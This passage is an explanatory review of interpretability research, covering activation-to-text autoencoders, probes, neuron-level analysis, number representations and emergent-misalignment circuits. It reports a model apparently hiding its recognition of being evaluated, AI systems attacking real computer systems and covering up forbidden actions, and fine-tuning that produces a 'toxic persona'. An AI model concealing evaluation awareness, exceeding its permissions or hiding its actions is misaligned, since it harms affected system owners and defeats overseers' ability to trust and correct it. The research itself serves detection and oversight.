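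Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produce whole descriptions of a model's hidden states. They train one copy of the model to turn a hidden state into text and another to reconstruct the hidden state from that text. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. The descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they included things the model could infer about a user, such as occupation. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognized that it was being evaluated but hadn't said so. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

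The descriptions needed checking because the training doesn't explicitly reward true ones. Suppose the first copy wrote "the user is lying" whenever a conversation was about money. The second copy could learn to turn those words into a hidden state about money, and the pair would do well in training with a false description. Descriptions are also limited to human vocabulary. Many of the dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found in image models had no obvious human name. A tool that has to use words might name such a dimension after the nearest human concept, which would hide the difference between them.

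| Method | What it needs | What it can answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization gradient | The model's responses to a graded series of cases | Which cases does the model treat alike? | Different processes can produce the same curve |
| Linear probe | Hidden states and labelled examples | Can a weighted sum recover this property? | The model may not use the property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hidden states from many texts | Which few directions can rebuild each state? | It can drop weak but important signals |
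| Activation patching | Suitable pairs of inputs and a way to change hidden states | Does this part affect the answer? | Other parts may also affect it |
| Activity-to-text tools | Hidden states and, usually, a trained translator | Which words describe this state? | A plausible description may be false |

### An easy feature and a hard one

Several of these methods, and the maps that researchers make from hidden states, rely on the assumption that a strong signal is an important one. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on networks whose task they knew exactly. Each network received a list of 32 zeros and ones and had to report the value of one particular entry, which was easy, and whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which was hard.

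The network learned to answer both questions perfectly, even for new lists. A simple weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer could recover either answer. But *Representation biases* reports that the answer to the easy question explained over 50 per cent of the variation in that layer, while the answer to the hard one explained only about 5 per cent.

A weak signal can still control an answer, because the next layer can give it a large weight. A signal of 0.1 with a weight of 40 contributes as much as a signal of 1 with a weight of 4. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the hidden states along the direction for each feature. They could reverse the network's answer to the question about that feature for every input, without changing its answers to the other question. Reversing the answers to the hard question took a smaller shift.

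Yet some common methods almost miss the hard feature. *Principal component analysis* finds the directions along which hidden states vary most, using the same kind of calculation as Torgerson's scaling method. A plot of the top two components showed two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better.

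Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has the same problem. Suppose that a difference in the easy feature adds 10 to the squared distance between two hidden states and a difference in the hard feature adds 1. Two other networks compute only one feature each:

| What differs between the inputs | Network with both features | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy feature | 10 | 1 | 0 |
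| Hard feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The first network computes both features equally well, but its distances correlate at 0.996 with those of the easy-only network and at −0.42 with those of the hard-only network. Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. Some networks trained on hard questions even looked more like networks trained on easy questions than like others trained on the same hard questions.

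The imbalance partly reflects the order of learning, since networks tend to learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A hard feature can also take more forms inside a network. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two statements is true by checking that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. Or it can check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". These methods produce different intermediate results in the hidden layers, and a measure of the final answer alone misses some of them. When the researchers trained on the hard feature first and counted every pattern in the inputs relevant to it, they found no remaining advantage for the easy feature.

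Rare features also took up less of the variation than common ones, even when the network computed both perfectly. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour sooner. Because these biases don't always favour the feature that is easiest to learn, a researcher can't apply a standard correction for difficulty.

The strength of a feature's signal affects what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden states to predict a label that correlated with both features. When both features predicted the label very reliably, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. If fine-tuning works similarly, measuring how strongly a language model represents each feature could help a trainer predict which one will control a new behaviour.

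Lampinen and colleagues think that analysing hidden states is still useful. The easy feature affects the network's answers, and two networks that share it share part of their computation. They doubt only that the analysis will readily give a complete account, because a researcher who doesn't already know about a hard feature may not notice it. They recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible, including under many conditions. In the networks with two features, this would show that the easy feature explained only half of the answers.

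### Same answers, different insides

Lampinen and colleagues' extreme example is *homomorphic encryption*, a way of computing with data that stays encrypted. A hospital could send patients' encrypted ages to another company, which could calculate the average without being able to read the ages or the result. Decrypting the state at any step would give the same numbers as an ordinary calculation, but a linear probe for age would probably find nothing in the encrypted state. The method is too slow for many practical purposes, and they suggest that similar practical limits may push brains and neural networks towards simpler formats.

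Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically how much freedom a network has. They study networks with two sets of weights and no non-linear function, so the hidden state is h = W₁x and the output is

y = W₂W₁x

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. For example, Q could multiply the first entry of every hidden state by 10, and the next layer would then divide that entry by 10. If the hidden states of two inputs had differed by 1 in that entry, they would now differ by 10, but the network would give the same answers.

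Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden states of one network in the shape of an elephant. They also took a non-linear network that recognized handwritten digits and arranged its hidden states for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its answers on its training images. Two networks can also have identical hidden states and give different answers, because their last sets of weights differ.

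These results show which networks are possible, not which ones training usually produces. The digit network's hidden states reflected its task before Braun and colleagues altered it. They also found that making a linear network as resistant as possible to small random changes in its weights forces its hidden states to reflect the structure of the task. Neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs requires hidden states like these. When hidden states match the structure of a task, training may have favoured networks that tolerate small changes in their weights. Researchers who compare two networks should therefore ask how each was trained before treating similar hidden states as evidence that the networks compute the same thing.

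### Does each neuron have one job?

If each part of a network stood for one concept, researchers could list the network's concepts without labels or a second network. The natural candidates are its *neurons*, the units that each compute one number in a layer. For years most researchers thought neurons were unsuitable, because many respond to apparently unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate those concepts.

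In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this view was mostly wrong. Cammarata splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and its negative activity, and counts them separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In Cammarata's account, a neuron's job grows by branching. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself".

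Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. This matters for concepts because a neuron can have a single understandable function and still not match a human concept. The neuron for "do it yourself" responds in the same way to "iy" and "do it yourself". Its training history explains why, but a person wouldn't put them in one category.

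*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's more technical companion study, reports that most neurons in another Qwen model have one dominant role, though some have several. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy S−, however. The description "ships" would pass this test even for a neuron that responded only to the Titanic, so passages about other ships would test the description better. The researchers also used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' activity word by word. Substituting this simulated activity repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neurons off.

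Research from Anthropic also supports this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in a Llama model was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and its effect was to make the word "John" more likely. As with Blough's imaginary pigeons, two inputs can call for the same response without being similar in any other way.

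A network may be hard to understand even if each of its neurons is understandable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per word or piece of a word to predict almost as well as it does with all of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5 per cent, compared with 37.9 per cent), but about twenty times as many in total. This is consistent with Cammarata's estimate that most neurons have one main job, but explaining a single prediction of a larger model may involve many more jobs.

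Neurons are also not yet the best detectors. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by function usually recognized harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword searches. Labels are still an advantage for someone who already knows which human concept to look for.

### Nearer goals

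While this debate continued, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

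One of Lindsey's reasons is that AI systems have already done things their developers didn't want, such as attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to these actions, and even a partial explanation can help them. Another reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its outputs may miss more of what leads to its decisions.

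The best argument against relying on behavioural tests alone is that they can't distinguish two mechanisms that give the same response in every case tested. Some of Braun and colleagues' networks, for example, give the same output for every possible input and differ only internally. That difference can still matter later, because changes to their weights disrupt some of these networks much more than others.

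A more practical example is training meant to make models forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. After such training, a model does badly on questions about the subject, whether it has lost the knowledge or merely stopped giving the answers. Shone and Dunlap examined neurons and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing with prompts might eventually reveal hidden knowledge too, but only if the tester thinks of a prompt that brings the answers back.

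## Do behaviour and internals agree when both are measured?

When a network's weights are public, an experimenter can record every number it computes and the probability of every possible answer, whereas a neuroscientist can record only a small share of the cells in a pigeon's brain while the bird sorts pictures. The experimenter can also run the same input again with some of those numbers changed. The experimenter can therefore check whether a map made from the model's answers matches the arrangement of its hidden states, and whether the model uses that arrangement.

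### Five thousand nouns

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared the answers of eight language models with their hidden states. Each model had 7 to 14 billion weights. The study used 5,000 common English nouns and two tasks from psychology. In the *forced-choice* task, a model was given a noun, such as "dog", with a list of up to 16 others, and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 such lists, which together paired it once with each of the other 4,999. In the *free-association* task, the model produced five words that it associated with "dog", and repeated this 126 times for each noun. The two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials in total and gave about the same number of responses per noun.

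The researchers counted two nouns as similar if they drew similar responses. For example, "dog" and "wolf" are similar if a model tends to pick the same words for both. They then measured how similar the nouns' hidden states were at each layer, and correlated the two tables of similarities. For comparison, they did the same with the hidden states of the other seven models and with two older, simpler language systems, FastText and BERT.

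| Source of the similarities | Average correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Free association did badly mainly because it gives little information about unrelated words. A noun drew only about 22 different responses on average, so two nouns chosen at random seldom shared any, and the answers can't show whether "dog" is closer to "ladder" or to "violin". The two tasks were almost equally good at identifying close neighbours. Forced choice found 20 per cent of the five nouns nearest to a given noun in the hidden states, and free association found 18 per cent.

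The correlation with hidden-state similarity is 0.43 for forced choices and 0.74 for the other models. Schiekiera and colleagues point out that the first figure is 58 per cent of the second. The gap looks larger in terms of variation explained, which is the square of the correlation. Forced choices account for roughly 18 per cent of the variation in hidden-state similarity, and the other models for roughly 55 per cent.

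### What can outsiders learn about a closed model?

The researchers also tested whether a model's answers help predict its hidden-state similarities once other models have been taken into account. They made these predictions for nouns not used in the fitting. FastText, BERT and the other seven models together explained 57 per cent of the variation on average. Forced choices added about 2 percentage points, and free associations added only 0.2. The 2-point gain depended on first subtracting the average hidden state from each noun's hidden state, and without that step forced choices added only 0.4 points.

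Yet a simple classifier could identify which of the eight models had made the forced choices 99.96 per cent of the time, using only one noun's pattern of similarities to 1,000 others. With free associations, it was right 58.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. So the models' choices differ in consistent ways that explain little about how their hidden states differ. Some of the differences in choices may just be answering habits, such as a preference for words near the start of the list.

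An outsider can give the same task to a model whose weights are secret, because it requires only answers. For common nouns, though, the hidden states of several open models would probably be a better guide to the closed model's hidden states than its answers are, provided that the closed model resembles the open ones. An average of other models can't show what is unusual about the closed model, so it is little help in finding a concept mismatch.

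Even an open model has no single internal map to compare with its behaviour. Forced choices matched the hidden states best about 30 per cent of the way through the network when the prompt focused on the noun, but about 72 per cent of the way through when the noun's hidden states were averaged over 50 ordinary sentences. Distances between hidden states mostly reflect a model's strongest signals, as Lampinen's experiments with easy and hard features showed, so the answers may depend on the hidden states even when the correlation is modest.

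### Weber's law in language models

Nouns have no physical scale, but numbers do. In 1834 Ernst Weber described a regularity in how people notice differences. If you can only just tell a weight of 100 grams from one of 120, you will need about 1,200 grams to notice a difference from 1,000. In symbols,

ΔS/S = k

where S is the size of the stimulus and ΔS is the smallest change that the subject notices. The constant k is the *Weber fraction*, here 0.2, and a smaller one means finer discrimination. A logarithmic scale suits such a subject, because equal ratios cover equal distances on it. The logarithms of 100 and 120 are as far apart as those of 1,000 and 1,200.

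Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, looked for this law in the hidden states and answers of language models. The two main models, versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained to follow instructions, read sentences about numbers from 1 to 1,000, durations from a second to a year, and distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. For both models and all three kinds of quantity, differences between the quantities' logarithms predicted the distances between hidden states better than plain differences did at all 16 layers in the main analysis. In the layers where Llama's pattern for numbers was clearest, differences between logarithms explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation, while plain differences explained 14 to 32 per cent. Other scales that compress large quantities similarly might fit as well.

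The models then had to say which of two differently worded quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Cacioli later added a Qwen model.

| Model | Correct answers about numbers (%) | Estimated Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78.5 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | 74.8 | 0.53 |
| Qwen | 83.9 | 0.18 |

People's Weber fractions for numbers are usually between 0.10 and 0.25. The estimates for Llama and Qwen are in that range but very uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen. There is better evidence that the ratio between the numbers matters. Llama's accuracy rose from 75 per cent when the numbers differed by 5 per cent to 89 per cent when one was three times the other, and the ratio predicted its accuracy better than the absolute difference did. The absolute difference was the better predictor for Mistral.

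Mistral also scored 50 per cent when comparing ordinary numerals, such as 47 and 83, because it favoured one answer position. The format of the question probably caused this, since both main models compared numerals with over 97 per cent accuracy when given the prompts for a later experiment. Cacioli's conclusion that Mistral represents the size of numbers but cannot use it to compare them therefore seems too strong.

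### Is a year longer than 200 days?

Both main models performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, although their hidden states arranged these quantities logarithmically, as they did numbers. From the hidden states alone, a researcher might have expected the models to compare durations as well as they compared numbers.

However, the durations and distances were in mixed units, so a model comparing "1 year" with "200 days" had to convert one into the other. The models' hidden states for equal amounts in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less alike than those for different amounts in the same unit, which suggests that the models had trouble converting. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with a single unit if this happened, but didn't. We therefore don't know whether the models would still have failed to compare amounts in the same unit, such as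 40 seconds and 90 seconds.

Other evidence points to the units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested newer models on lengths and masses. The models usually answered correctly when the two amounts were very different but made many mistakes when the amounts were close. The pattern of mistakes suggested that the models combined two rough cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger. These cues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit.

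The researchers first identified the two cues from behaviour. In one Qwen model, for lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained only 2 per cent of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer, while the two cues explained 76 per cent. The researchers then found the parts of the model's hidden states that matched each cue and replaced them with the same parts from other comparisons. The answers changed as the cues predicted, more reliably than when the researchers replaced the parts that best matched the two lengths on a common scale.

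The model's concept of "longer" doesn't match people's when two lengths are similar. People may also misjudge similar lengths, but which one is longer shouldn't depend on the size of the numeral. A test that used only very different lengths would miss the problem.

### The clearest map may come too late

To test whether Llama and Mistral use their logarithmic scales, Cacioli trained a probe to read the logarithm of a number from the hidden states. Cacioli then shifted the hidden states along the probe's direction while the model compared two quantities, and measured how much the probability of its answer changed.

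| Model and layer | Change in probability (percentage points) | Effect relative to random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 2.8 | 4.1 times |
| Llama, layer 23 (clearest pattern) | 0.1 | 1.2 times |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 1.1 | 2.9 times |
| Mistral, layer 22 (clearest pattern) | 0.1 | 2.3 times |

The shift had the most effect in the earlier layers and almost none where the logarithmic pattern was clearest. Cacioli found the same at the boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers.

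These results need caution because the largest effect was under 3 points, and the paper's text gives the change at Llama's layer 23 as 1.1 points instead of 0.1. The probe is also weak evidence of which direction is right, because it had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, so it could have matched any 26 values perfectly. Cacioli checked that the probe's direction roughly agreed with the main axis along which the hidden states varied, but other directions would have fitted the numbers just as well.

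The later layers may also have had little effect because the model had already made its comparison. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traced how a Qwen model, the same one Cacioli had added, finishes sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Around the middle of the network, an *attention head* (a part of a layer that moves information between words) copies the size of the first number to the place where the model reads the second. A dozen neurons in that layer and the next do much of the comparing. After that, a single direction in the hidden states indicates which number is larger. If Llama works similarly, changing how it represents a number's size at layer 23 of 32 would be too late to affect the answer.

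One of their experiments shows how easily a researcher could misread such a direction. They copied part of the hidden state from a run with 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10, and the model then gave 3 as the maximum. The copied part had carried the information that the first number was larger, rather than the number 60.

Qwen's hidden states for numbers lie on a curve, but shifting them along one straight direction was enough to change its comparisons. So the most striking shape on a map of hidden states isn't necessarily what the model uses for a given task. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that the model needs this direction, because it may have other ways to reach the same answer.

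### A villain among two million directions

Internal evidence is especially helpful when behaviour is hard to explain. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on insecure code or bad advice leads it to give harmful answers on other subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions. They asked the model the same 44 questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 directions whose activity had increased most. Then they added each direction to the original model's hidden states and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. The strongest of these was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona".

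Adding this direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The researchers limited how much they added or subtracted so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. Among the models they examined, the change in the direction's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

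From the model's behaviour alone, we could guess that the bad examples had taught it to act like a malicious person, but they might instead have taught it several separate bad habits. The internal evidence supports the first explanation. It suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a type of character that the model had already learned from its training text.

The researchers still needed the model's answers to find out what each direction did, because nobody could have predicted this reliably from the directions' names. The "toxic persona" direction led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while a direction connected with sarcasm did produce factual errors.

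The toxic persona also became more active before the models gave misaligned answers. When 5 per cent of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, its activity had already increased substantially, but the models still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The early increase doesn't prove that the models with 5 per cent would ever have misbehaved, but it was a good reason to check the training data.

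Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew which behaviour to look for and which questions would bring it out, and the fine-tuning was brief. Finding an unknown fault after months of training would be much harder.

### Do separately trained models share the same parts?

Fine-tuning a model on bad medical, financial or sports advice leads to similar misbehaviour, but the causes inside the model may differ. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) looked for common parts in three copies of a small Qwen model, each fine-tuned on one of these kinds of advice.

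For each copy, the researchers computed a direction for misalignment by subtracting the average hidden state for good answers from the average for misaligned ones. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the original in that direction. The same three heads were in the top five for all three models. Three random sets of five would share even one head less than one time in a thousand.

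Next, the researchers replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model:

| Bad advice used in training | Misaligned answers (%) | Top five heads replaced (%) | Random heads replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

They also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between models. On average, the outputs from another model's heads restored between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect that a model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The heads therefore seem to function similarly in all three models, which supports the idea that the models treat dangerous advice on different subjects as the same kind of thing.

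More than half of the misalignment from medical advice remained after the replacement, so other parts must contribute too. The figures come from only nine questions. The three models started from the same weights and used the same random seed, which may be why they changed in the same places.

### When does one kind of evidence correct the other?

A behavioural test can miss information that a model has. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models answered correctly only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, and two of them nearly always chose the second number. But a linear probe could read the right answer from the models' hidden states with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy.

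The probe suggests that the models did compare numbers in different notations but failed to use the comparison in their answers. From the answers alone, a tester might have concluded that they couldn't make the comparison. Fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy to 92 per cent, though it may have taught them a new way to compare the numbers as well as how to report the result.

Behavioural tests can understate what a model has learned. Probes can overstate what it uses because, as Yuchi and colleagues note, they show only what the hidden states contain. Internal evidence was more reliable when the models failed on mixed notation, and when a small share of bad examples had changed GPT-4o without affecting its test results. Llama's hidden states seemed to show that it could compare durations, but in that case its behaviour was the more reliable evidence. Neither kind of evidence alone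 shows what causes an answer, so both Cacioli and Wang's team also had to change the hidden states and check whether the answers changed.

### Changing a concept and testing it again

These methods fit together into one procedure:

1. Map the behaviour. Measure gradients, run transfer tests or collect similarity judgments, and use them to guess the controlling feature.
2. Find the matching direction. Compare hidden states for pairs of cases that differ only in that feature.
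3. Change the hidden states along that direction, by several amounts and at several layers. Make changes of the same size in random directions as a control.
4. Repeat the behavioural test on new cases, and check whether the results changed as the guess predicts.

Take the model that labels used-car sellers' statements, and suppose that the transfer test shows it relying mostly on falsity (F) and a little on intent to mislead (I). Its score for "deceptive" might be 6F + 2I − 4, where F and I are each 0 or 1 as before. If the trainer has found the right directions, removing each feature should change the scores like this:

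| Seller's statement | No change | Falsity removed | Intent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False and meant to mislead | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| True but misleading | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| False but sincere | 2 | −4 | 2 |
| True and sincere | −4 | −4 | −4 |

A positive score means the model answers "deceptive". Removing the falsity direction should lower the score by 6 for both kinds of false statement and leave the scores for true statements unchanged. If the scores for true statements fell too, removing the direction might only make the model more reluctant to say "deceptive". The trainer could also repeat the similarity judgments after removing it. If honest mistakes moved away from lies on the new map, the same direction would be affecting both the labels and the judgments. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest a similar test for their nouns, which would change the hidden states and check whether a model's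 choices shift as predicted.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) came close to carrying out the whole procedure in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The model gave most of the probability to Friday and some of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. A map based on these probabilities arranged the days in a loop. The hidden states for the seven days also formed a loop, and the distances between days along the two loops correlated at 0.99.

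The researchers then moved the hidden state from one day to another. When they followed the loop from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they took the straight line between the two states, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and the model sometimes favoured unrelated words. They also chose a smooth sequence of answers and searched for hidden states that would produce it. The states they found followed the loop more closely than the straight line did. Months, letters and ages gave similar results.

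The match is close partly because the hidden states came from layer 28 of 32, near the output, where they should resemble the answers. Weekdays have a known order, so the researchers could easily tell whether a map was sensible. To check a map of lies and half-truths, which have no agreed order, an experimenter would need human judgments of the same cases.

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that researchers should follow the natural curve of the hidden states when they change them. But moving them in a straight line was enough to control Qwen's comparisons of numbers, so it is safer to try both. A change that has no effect isn't conclusive, because other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a part that a researcher has removed. If removing falsity left the car model's labels unchanged, the trainer should try other layers, and several at once, before deciding that the model doesn't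 use it.
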